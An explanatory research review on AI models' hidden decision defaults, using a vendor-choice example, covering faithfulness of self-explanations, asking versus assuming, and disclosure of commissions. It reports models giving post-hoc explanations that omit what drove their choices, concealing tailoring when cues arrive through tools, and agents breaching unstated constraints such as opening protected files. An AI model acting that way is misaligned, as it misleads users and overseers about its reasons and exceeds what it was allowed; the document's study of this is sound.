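But a model can mention a factor without reporting its effect. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant", and the search counted such dismissals as citing the factor. If those details did change Grok's decisions, its report would be false, which is worse than incomplete, and the search would have discarded the case. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removed too much for Grok.

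#### Preferences inferred from files

Where a model finds information can affect whether it mentions that information in its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model a clue about the user's outlook, such as being politically conservative, and then a question on which people with different outlooks disagree. One question was about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call.

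The researchers checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's outlook included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, this was less common when the clue came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less common when the model had to infer the outlook from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

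Some of these answers might have matched the user's outlook even without the clue. Averaged across models, only 43 to 58 percent of the answers matched it, depending on the condition. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model otherwise took no firm position. Their finding is a reason to be cautious about purchasing agents that read a company's files. An agent might infer from old emails that the company is short of money and recommend the cheapest vendor without recording that assumption.

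### Principles stated in advance

Researchers can also ask a model for its general principles before it makes any choice. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) put 23 general questions to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each in ten wordings, and then gave the models concrete choices that involved the same principles. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to most of the general questions.

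Not all of these differences are contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve and hit one person instead of five, but not two people instead of five. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the stated principle, but someone can consistently accept one death to save five and reject two, because the principle doesn't say how many lives must be saved for each one lost.

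Another of their examples is more troubling. When GPT-4.1 played Peter, it preferred a very attractive partner who earned $70,000 to an average-looking one who earned $90,000. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the higher earner. Asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability. It never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed, so its explanation looks like a justification composed after the choice.

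The gap between a model's stated and actual priorities depends heavily on how researchers ask. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 abstract values with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because this removed its weakest preferences from the ranking. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Neither figure alone is enough to judge how accurately a model reports its priorities.

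Placing each model's stated ranking in its system prompt didn't reliably bring its choices into line with the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. A list of 16 values may be too long to apply, but the result is a reason for caution about trying to fix a model's defaults by having it write down its values and follow them.

### Whether an explanation predicts the next choice

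An explanation can be useful without being complete. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats an explanation as good if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model says it chose Vendor 2 for its punctuality, the buyer should be better able to predict what the model would choose if the delivery records changed.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this standard to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details. They did this with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

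gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80 to 85 percent is a gain of 25 percent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Models' explanations of their own answers therefore seem to contain information that other models' explanations lack.

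Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, so the stated principle hadn't determined its choice.

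When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Deliberate concealment of prejudice therefore doesn't seem to explain most of these failures. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty stating their most relevant criteria. If so, explanations may be least reliable for complicated trade-offs, where a buyer most needs them.

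*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises an objection to tests of this kind: a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per case, so some of the apparently misleading explanations may reflect this variation.

### Training models to explain themselves

Plunkett and colleagues used training to improve reports about weights, and others have done so for other kinds of explanation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Before training, the model got both parts right 8.9 percent of the time. It said its answer would change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the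 hint changed its answer in about half.

After training, a copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time. A Llama model of similar size, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, did so 58.1 percent of the time. This suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, though Qwen might just be better at this task. Another experiment makes the advantage more believable, because a small Llama model learned to describe its own internal features better than a Llama model almost nine times its size did.

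A planted hint is easy to study because the researchers already know what to ask about. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. When converting a program to MATLAB, one of the models studied replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB requests but never with R or JavaScript, so this was a default that no user had asked for.

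They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models' answers improved, and the improvement carried over to new sources of prompts and to planted hints. Training the models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. This is a serious limitation because a yes-or-no question works only for someone who already suspects the cause, whereas an open-ended explanation could reveal one that nobody had thought of.

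Reading a model's internal activity hasn't yet solved this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe the activity inside a smaller model and asked it to predict how edits would affect that model's behaviour. None of the tools made Claude's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

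### Checking a report against new choices

A model's report is most useful for deciding what to test. If the stated reason for choosing Vendor 2 is punctuality, the company can submit just the offers from Vendors 1 and 2 in a new conversation, with Vendor 2's on-time rate lowered from 98 to 91 percent. The extra $15,000 would then buy one percentage point instead of eight. If the model still recommends Vendor 2 after several repeats with the vendors listed in both orders, punctuality probably wasn't the reason. Raising Vendor 2's price step by step would show roughly where the recommendation changes, which the model's explanation is unlikely to reveal.

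For a small purchase, the model's explanation alone may be enough, since it is somewhat informative and a mistake costs little. When the stakes are high, Li and colleagues advise always checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods. A bank or an employer that handles thousands of applications needs more than a few repeats, which would almost certainly miss an effect as small as Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7 points for religion. Finding that effect took paired versions of 2,500 loan applications, and the model usually would not have mentioned it if asked for its reasons.

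## Asking, assuming silently, or stating the assumption

A model can often avoid the work of testing a recommendation afterward by addressing the missing priority when it answers. Vendor 1 is cheaper and Vendor 2 is more punctual, so a model that doesn't know the company's priorities has four options. It can ask what late deliveries cost the company. It can answer conditionally: "Vendor 2 if a percentage point of punctuality is worth at least $1,875 a year to you, otherwise Vendor 1." It can state an assumption: "I assumed late deliveries are expensive for you, so I recommend Vendor 2." Or it can recommend Vendor 2 without mentioning any assumption.

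A question or a conditional answer is neutral but less decisive, because it leaves the choice to the company. When the model makes an assumption, whether silently or openly, it makes the choice itself. The best response depends on the drawbacks of each for the user.

### What each response costs

In a made-up example, 70 percent of the users who send a certain request want option A and 30 percent want option B. A wrong choice uses up 10 units of a user's time and money, and answering a question uses up 2.

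If a model silently chooses A, 30 percent of its users lose 10 each, an average loss of 3 per user. Asking reduces the average loss to 2, because every user loses 2 by being asked but always gets the right choice.

If the model chooses A and states its assumption, some of the users who wanted B will notice and correct it. Suppose 80 percent of them do, at a cost of 1 each. The average cost is then

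0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.84

This takes much less effort than asking because the 70 percent who wanted A don't have to do anything. A conditional answer could take even less if everyone spends only 0.5 units of effort reading both branches and then picks the right one. But conditional answers quickly become unwieldy, since five unstated either/or priorities can produce 32 combinations. An agent that has to place an order also can't place it conditionally.

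Asking is the best of the three options when the action cannot be undone. If an agent signs a three-year contract and only then states its assumption, the correction comes too late. In this case, stating the assumption has an average loss of 3, the same as staying silent, while asking still has a loss of 2. An agent that states its assumption and waits for approval before signing is in effect asking.

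Asking can also be the better choice when a mistake can be fixed but only with difficulty. If the penalty for a correction is 6 instead of 1, perhaps because the agent has to redo hours of work, stating the assumption has an average penalty of 2.04, slightly more than asking.

The result also depends on how many users notice the assumption. With a correction penalty of 1, stating the assumption carries a lower penalty than asking only if more than about 37 percent of the users who wanted B correct the choice.

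M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the same reasoning to define the value of a question:

value of a question = expected result of the best choice after the answer − expected result of the best choice now

In the example, the best choice without an answer has an expected loss of 3, and the answer reduces this to 0. The question is therefore worth 3, which is more than the loss of 2 from asking it. A question is worth nothing if no answer to it could change the choice. Asking the company about its industry might help a model guess, but asking whether a point of punctuality is worth more than $1,875 would determine the choice.

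This calculation works only if the model accurately estimates how divided its users are. A model that wrongly estimates that 95 percent of them want A will put the expected loss from not asking at 0.5 and won't ask.

### How well models guess

Assuming silently does no harm when the model guesses correctly, and for some kinds of requirement models usually do. *What Prompts Don't Say* describes a test with 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements, and the researchers measured how often the models' answers met the other 10.

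In 41.1 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini met an unspecified requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, where the share was 70.7 percent. The share was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather.

This pattern makes sense because nearly everyone likes a summary at the top, so a model can learn that preference once and apply it everywhere. But buyers differ in how much they would pay for punctuality. The researchers didn't test such trade-offs, and the 41.1 percent probably overstates how well a model would guess them.

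A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o released during 2024 and three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After an update, 5.9 percent of the unspecified requirements became more than 20 percent less likely to be met, almost twice the rate for specified ones. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, for example, answers became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. A company that had never asked for skimmable answers would have had no reason to check for this change.

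All these models are old, and newer ones may guess unstated criteria better. Even if they do, updates will still be a problem, because a developer can change a default without knowing which customers rely on it.

Stating every requirement doesn't work well either. As the researchers raised the number of requirements in a prompt from 1 to 19, the models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19 percent. Using an automatic optimiser to leave out requirements the model already met worked better, improving accuracy and shortening the prompts by 43 percent. After every update, the company would still need to test the requirements it had left out.

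### How often agents ask

Two studies from October 2026 measured what agents do when a request is incomplete. In both, most agents rarely asked.

#### Research reports

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report with sources. The study began with questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent over two weeks. In 176 cases, the researcher's final version of a question contained information missing from the first. A third of those first versions left out preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer.

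The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets and gave the edited questions to three agents. One version removed only the preferences, while another also removed the limits on the question's scope and the precise technical terms. The table shows how the agents responded, as a percentage of runs. Each range covers the three test sets.

| Agent | What was missing | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
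|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | Preferences | 0 | 11.1–37.9 | 62.1–88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | Preferences | 0–2.1 | 8.7–36.5 | 61.5–91.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Preferences | 0 | 3.7–13.8 | 86.2–96.3 |
| DR Tulu-8B | All three | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | All three | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | All three | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

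Only GPT-5.4 asked with any regularity, and only when a question was missing much more than preferences.

Not asking about preferences may have been reasonable here, because removing them usually lowered report quality only a little, and often not by a statistically significant amount. Removing all three kinds of information lowered the scores by 26 to 65 percent. However, the scores mainly reflect whether a report covered the expected content, so they could miss much of what a user with strong preferences would dislike.

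The reports written from incomplete questions also gave little sign that anything was wrong. Their citations supported their claims about as well as those in reports written from the full questions. One question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of recognizing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, and large gaps do more damage, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Nobody corrected the stated assumptions, so the experiment also didn't measure the main benefit of stating them.

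#### Tasks with missing goals, context or constraints

A wrong assumption in a report wastes time, but one made by an agent that can change files or open accounts may do more harm. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. Each task had a complete version and versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the tasks in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work, for a total of 20,160 runs.

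The next table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded on each measure. Agents that asked a question received no reply, so the last column estimates the success rate if they had received one. It replaces the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered |
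|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, agents rarely produced the intended result, partly because some stopped to ask and got no answer. An estimate suggests that answering their questions would have nearly tripled the success rate.

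Missing constraints were worse in one important way, because a user could receive finished work and never learn that the agent had opened a file it was supposed to leave alone. Agents finished the task as often as with complete instructions, but no run both finished it and kept to the constraints. Answering the agents' questions would hardly have helped, because they seldom asked about constraints.

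Nobody had told the agents the rules that the researchers used to score them, so the zero doesn't mean that they were disobedient. Even a vague mention of the constraints in the instructions raised the share of runs that did both to 33.7 percent.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. The models asked in an average of 26.6 percent of the incomplete tasks in one harness, NullClaw, but in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. So a developer can't establish how readily a model asks by testing it in a single product.

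Neither study included a trade-off like price against punctuality. The closest case was a research question with a preference removed, and agents almost never asked about the missing preference.

### Training models to ask better questions

M R and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which questions to ask. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Qwen3-8B, a small model, then questioned another model playing the user, which had the full description but answered only what Qwen asked. Training rewarded Qwen for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

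Training improved Qwen's questions but not its guesses about hidden details. With one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 percent, respectively.

Qwen was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the trained model could choose how many to ask, it generally asked too few and recovered fewer details than when the number was fixed. Deciding when to stop is harder to teach with this reward, which credited recovered details but had no penalty for taking up the user's time.

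The researchers then had 76 people describe a photograph to the trained and untrained models and answer the models' questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and they finished about a minute and a half sooner with the trained model. The resulting images were also closer to the photograph. However, the trained model's questions and people's answers to them were longer.

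These people could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer. A company choosing a vendor may never have worked out what a late delivery costs it, in which case it couldn't give the figure even if asked a good question. It might find it easier to say which of two concrete offers it would accept, but the experiment didn't test such questions.

The order of questions also matters. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They started with full profiles of people's taste in films and removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific. The model learned to ask the question that would restore each missing piece, so it asked about genres before directors.

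Asking general questions before specific ones feels natural in conversation, and a general answer can make many specific questions unnecessary, but this order isn't always the most efficient. For example, if every vendor on a list is cheap, asking about budget won't help the model choose between them, but asking about late deliveries could settle the choice.

Other methods decide whether to ask a question before writing it. M R and colleagues describe one called CLAM, which classifies a request as ambiguous or clear and asks only if it is ambiguous. But almost every request is ambiguous in some respect, so a classifier like this needs to predict whether the ambiguity could change the answer enough to justify an interruption.

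### Whether people catch a stated assumption

In the cost example, stating the assumption had little downside because 80 percent of the affected users corrected it. Interface studies give reasons to doubt that so many would do so in practice.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting a web-browsing agent's work. In the final study, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants always saw the usual record of the agent's steps, and for some tasks they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

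With the list, participants correctly spotted errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate overall. They were also about 0.85 standard deviations more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. One participant accepted results partly because the assumptions "make sense to me as well".

With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The participants were also checking someone else's task, so they had no preferences of their own to compare with the assumptions, and several said the list would be more useful in everyday work. Still, the increase in confidence is worrying, because a sensible-looking list can reassure people about an answer they should have checked. The list also repeated the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly marked a requirement as met, so did the interface. Like other self-reports, stated assumptions can leave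 out what actually influenced a choice.

Users may find an assumption easier to judge if they can see what would happen without it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium visit. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state and quotes the residents' price. The teacher checks the quote against the website, finds it matches, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. Seeing both prices would have alerted the teacher to the assumption.

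To test this idea, the researchers gave 48 people the results of data analyses, where reasonable choices of method can lead to opposite conclusions. Participants gave their opinion before and after seeing either one analysis or several. The researchers scored how far each person moved towards an extreme result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way), and seeing several analyses reduced this score by 0.28. People who saw only one rarely suggested specific alternatives when asked what they would try next.

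When participants had several analyses, they spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more mentally demanding. Increasing the number of analyses from three to nine seemed to add fairly little benefit, so a few well-chosen alternatives may be enough.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit in ordinary use, because the single analysis was always the most extreme one in one direction or the other. A typical agent's choice would be less misleading on average. The participants also only had to revise an opinion, not correct a decision, so the result doesn't directly apply to the example about 80 percent of the cost.

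The two interfaces have never been compared directly, but together they suggest how a model might word an assumption about vendors. "I assumed punctuality matters to you" is easy to accept because punctuality matters to almost everyone. If the model instead writes "If a point of punctuality is worth less than $1,875 a year to you, choose Vendor 1," the company can check the assumption and knows what to do if it is wrong.

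### What developers tell their models to do

The largest developers have written rules for these situations, but they leave most of the judgment to the model. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Asking is clearly better in this case, because the user may not be able to recover the files.

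The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to a list by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The *Model Spec* classes this as a guideline, a kind of rule that users and developers can override, so a company could tell its assistant never to ask questions. OpenAI listed no change to this guideline in its August 2026 revision.

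The term "background desiderata" appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. An unofficial *Glossary* defines the term as implicit standards and preferences that a response should meet even if the user never mentions them. For example, someone who asks for a bug fix in a Python program presumably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language.

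That principle works well for standards that nearly all users share. It gives less guidance when users differ, because a model can't meet unstated preferences for low prices and for punctuality if no vendor offers both.

It is hard to say how closely models follow these rules. OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. The phrase "as appropriate" also sets no threshold, so a low rate of questions doesn't by itself break the rule. GPT-5.4 asked about missing preferences in at most 2.1 percent of runs, and in the other runs a question may not have been worth the interruption. It is harder to defend how often it also failed to state an assumption, since one more sentence in a long report takes almost no time to read.

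Neither October study tested a Claude model. In Amplifying's tests of coding agents, newer Claude models asked questions or requested permission less often than older ones, but those figures don't show whether the questions newer models didn't ask would have been useful.

Models from the same developer can also behave very differently in another setting. When GPT-6.1-sol had to compare two finished answers under conflicting criteria, it declined to name a winner more than half the time. The conflict was easy to see in that comparison, whereas an agent partway through a task has to notice that something is missing.

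The clearest gap between OpenAI's rule and measured behaviour is in the tasks with missing constraints, where agents went ahead with actions that the user would have prohibited. An agent can't ask about every possible rule. But some of the tools in those tasks gave access to protected information, and an agent has a reason to check before using such a tool, even if nobody has prohibited its use.

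## Whether the defaults should be disclosed, and to whom

A company that asks a model to choose a vendor can't rely on the model's account of its priorities, so useful disclosure has to come from several sources. The model can add a sentence to its answer about the criteria it used. The developer can publish documentation of how each version of the model tends to choose. The deployer, the company that built the service on top of the model, can describe the instructions it has added. The developer and deployer can also let auditors test the system.

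The table shows what each form might contain if the model recommends Vendor 2. All the details are invented except the $1,875, which follows from the offers.

| Form of disclosure | Who provides it | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the answer | The model | "Choose Vendor 1 if a point of on-time delivery is worth less than $1,875 a year to you." |
| Documentation | The developer | In tests with no stated priority, this version paid between $1,500 and $2,500 a year for each point of punctuality and slightly favoured the vendor listed first. |
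| Notice of instructions | The deployer | The service tells the model to prefer vendors with a signed partner agreement. Vendor 2 has one and pays a 4 percent commission. |
| Access for auditors | The developer and the deployer | The exact model version and system prompt, permission to run thousands of test choices, and records of commissions. |

The sentence in the answer takes the least effort of these options, and its figure is the easiest to trust because it is correct even if the model can't determine why it picked Vendor 2. But the sentence doesn't reveal a commission or a habit of choosing whichever vendor is listed first.

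The developer can document a model's defaults but can't describe a system prompt that another company has yet to write. The deployer knows its own prompt but may know nothing about the model's weights. Auditors can measure the defaults that the model and prompt produce together, but the buyer may have signed the contract long before the auditors report.

### The case for disclosure

The company pays the invoices and deals with the late deliveries, so it should decide how much price matters relative to punctuality. Companies delegate such decisions all the time, and few ask their purchasing manager for a list of weights. But a purchasing manager works for one company, learns its priorities over years and can lose the job for ignoring them. A model that receives three offers and a one-line question has much less information about those priorities.

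Disclosure also lets a buyer correct a bad choice before paying for it. For a shop that values a point of punctuality at $500 a year, Vendor 2's better record is worth $4,000 a year. Vendor 2 charges $15,000 more, so following the recommendation would waste $11,000 a year. The owner could work this out if one sentence in the answer disclosed the default. A hospital pharmacy that values a point at $5,000 would read the same sentence and still accept the recommendation, because the better record is worth $40,000 a year to it.

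Some losses are too small for any one buyer to notice. Suppose 10,000 companies ask about these vendors. Half of them value a point at $1,750 and half at $2,000, but the model uses $2,000 for all of them and sends them all to Vendor 2. The 5,000 companies that should have chosen Vendor 1 each lose only $1,000 a year, but together they lose $5 million a year. Vendor 1 gets none of the customers, although it would have had half of them if each company had chosen by its own priorities.

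Switching to another model might not help a buyer avoid a default. Khan and colleagues measured which news outlets, academic journals and online retailers 12 models favoured when the content was the same. Models with strong preferences mostly shared them, perhaps because their training data overlaps. These were preferences for names rather than trade-offs between price and quality, and the models were fairly small, but the result shows how competing products could apply the same default. Disclosing the default in each answer would help individual buyers correct it, but somebody has to examine many recommendations together to see its effect on a market.

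If a developer documents its model's defaults and also publishes what it intended, outsiders could tell whether a default such as a willingness to pay for punctuality was intended. *What should go in a model spec?*, a checklist from the research organisation Forethought for deciding which rules belong in a model specification, points out that published training targets help outsiders study how training works.

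### Objections to disclosure

Too much disclosure can hide what matters. A choice of vendor may depend on price, punctuality, minimum orders, contract length and a dozen other attributes, and a buyer who receives a weight for each will probably read none of them. The model should mention only the assumptions that could plausibly reverse its recommendation. If Vendor 2 cost $80,500 instead of $95,000, it would be the better choice for anyone who valued a point at more than $62.50 a year, and hardly any buyer would need to be told about that threshold. At $95,000 the threshold is $1,875, and the model should disclose it because plenty of companies could fall on either side.

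More worrying, disclosure could lead people to trust the answer too much. In the interface study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw a list of the agent's assumptions were more confident when they accepted wrong answers. None of the studies described here tests whether telling buyers about a model's weights improves their purchases, so the case for disclosure rests partly on a guess about how people will use it. Buyers can at least check a threshold such as $1,875.

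Published weights can also look more exact than they are. If a developer reports that a model values a point of punctuality at $1,975, a buyer might conclude that the model will reliably choose Vendor 2, even if the estimate ranges from $1,500 to $2,500 depending on how the request is worded. Developers should publish the range and describe the requests they tested. The $1,875 threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on the offers.

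Some models don't weigh criteria consistently, and an update can change how the others weigh them, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash during the mock-store study. The results should still be published, but the documentation should be dated and the tests repeated after each update. A buyer would also benefit from learning that a model's choices depend mostly on list order, since the sensible response is to stop using it for those choices.

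However, the tests have to resemble real use. Khan and colleagues compared the sources that models preferred when asked directly with the sources they favoured when choosing between actual items, and the level of agreement varied widely. Asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices gave more weight to higher follower counts. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when the service was identified by name, but in only 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle. A developer can't test every product that other companies build on its model, so a deployer that handles many purchases or job applications needs to run its own tests.

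Sellers could use published weights to raise their prices. If Vendor 2 learned that a popular model values each point at $2,000, it could charge just under $96,000 and still get the recommendation, and the buyer would pay almost $1,000 more for the same service. But keeping the weights secret offers little protection, because a seller can estimate them by sending the model invented offers, as researchers do. A small buyer is less likely to go to that trouble, so secrecy would mainly keep the weights from buyers. A buyer can protect itself better by giving the model its own dollar value for each point, which the vendors don't know.

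Disclosure is more dangerous when it reveals cues that have nothing to do with quality. Customers benefit if a vendor learns that models give weight to punctuality and starts delivering on time, but not if it learns which phrase in a product title wins sales. Khan and colleagues warn that dishonest sellers could imitate the names of brands that models favour. Developers could publish the weights on real attributes but report exploitable cues only to auditors until they have fixed them.

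### When the provider profits from the recommendation

Suppose the deployer earns a 4 percent commission from Vendor 2, or $3,800 a year, and nothing from Vendor 1. For a company that values a point of punctuality at $1,500, Vendor 1 is better by $3,000. If the service gives the commission the same weight as the buyer's money, it ranks Vendor 2 ahead by $800. A researcher who saw only the service's choices would conclude that it valued a point at $1,975, mistaking the financial interest for a strong preference for punctuality.

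An auditor could separate the two by keeping the offers the same and moving the commission to Vendor 1. If the recommendation moved with it, the commission was the cause. The buyer can't run this test, because it doesn't control the commission and may not know that one exists. A notice from the deployer that "we may earn a commission" would reveal the conflict but not how much it affected the recommendation, so a reader still wouldn't know whether to follow it.

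Advertising in assistants makes the question of disclosure more pressing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). A labelled ad beside an answer creates a milder conflict of interest than a commission because the recommendation can stay the same, but the reader still has to trust that it does.

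Ownership can create a conflict of interest even without payment. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic owns, far more often than Codex did, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the ownership influenced this. Forethought lists impartiality towards the developer and its staff among the qualities a model specification could include. If people came to expect this of several models, they would notice and object if one developer dropped it. If the commitment were public, an employee who discovered that the company was training a model to favour a paying partner could also point to the rule it had broken.

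### Typical, neutral or ethical defaults

A developer could fully disclose its defaults and still have chosen bad ones. There is a separate dispute about whether defaults should follow the typical user's priorities, stay neutral, or take account of people outside the conversation.

Suppose Vendor 2's deliveries emit 40 more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year than Vendor 1's, and each tonne does $100 of damage to other people. Vendor 2 costs $15,000 more, but its better punctuality is worth $17,600 to a company that values each point of punctuality at $2,200, so choosing it leaves the company $2,600 better off. Counting the $4,000 of damage would reverse the recommendation.

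Supporters of ethical defaults argue that no default is neutral. An assistant that ignores emissions in effect gives them zero weight, and one that recommends whatever most people buy helps preserve their habits, including harmful ones. Some supporters want assistants to suggest plant-based recipes or lower-emission travel when a user hasn't stated a preference, explain why, and make it easy to opt out.

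A model choosing between vendors must give emissions some weight, even if that weight is zero, but this doesn't entitle the developer to use whichever weight it thinks best. If the company using the model would have ignored emissions, the model respects the company's authority by giving them zero weight instead of applying the developer's moral judgment. The model can also be neutral in the sense of not favouring its developer, a paying vendor or one side of a dispute, even though any weights on price and punctuality will help some vendors more than others.

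Forethought gives a reason for caution that applies even to people who share the ethical aims. Its example is a journalist who always tries to do what is best for everyone and is reporting on a dispute between a company and activists. The journalist might give the activists more space and sympathy, which would do harm if the activists were wrong, and would give readers good reason to trust journalism less.

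Forethought finds it plausible that AI models should have "proactive prosocial drives", but warns that developers may struggle to switch these off cleanly for roles that require neutrality, such as negotiating or judging. Scoring bids for a public contract also requires neutrality. If the published criteria are price and punctuality, a hidden bonus for low emissions would be unfair to the bidders, even if the cause is good.

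Forethought also judges a rule by whether people with very different worldviews could accept the reasons for it. A rule against recommending parts that may injure bystanders easily meets this criterion. Charging $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide is harder to justify to everyone, and a default of vegetarian catering is harder still.

Matching the typical user's priorities avoids these arguments but considers only the buyer, not others the purchase affects. Models also don't consistently do this now. In the battery test by Arunasalam and colleagues, all six models always paid extra for privacy, although 30 percent of the people did not. A developer that claims to follow its users' priorities should be able to explain such a gap.

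For most social effects, the best default is probably for the model to mention them but not weigh them in its recommendation. For example, it could say, "Vendor 2's deliveries also emit about 40 more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year," and let the company decide whether that matters. This isn't neutral either, because the developer still has to choose which effects to mention, but the company can see the suggestion and reject it. If an option poses a serious physical danger to other people, though, the model should weigh that without being asked.

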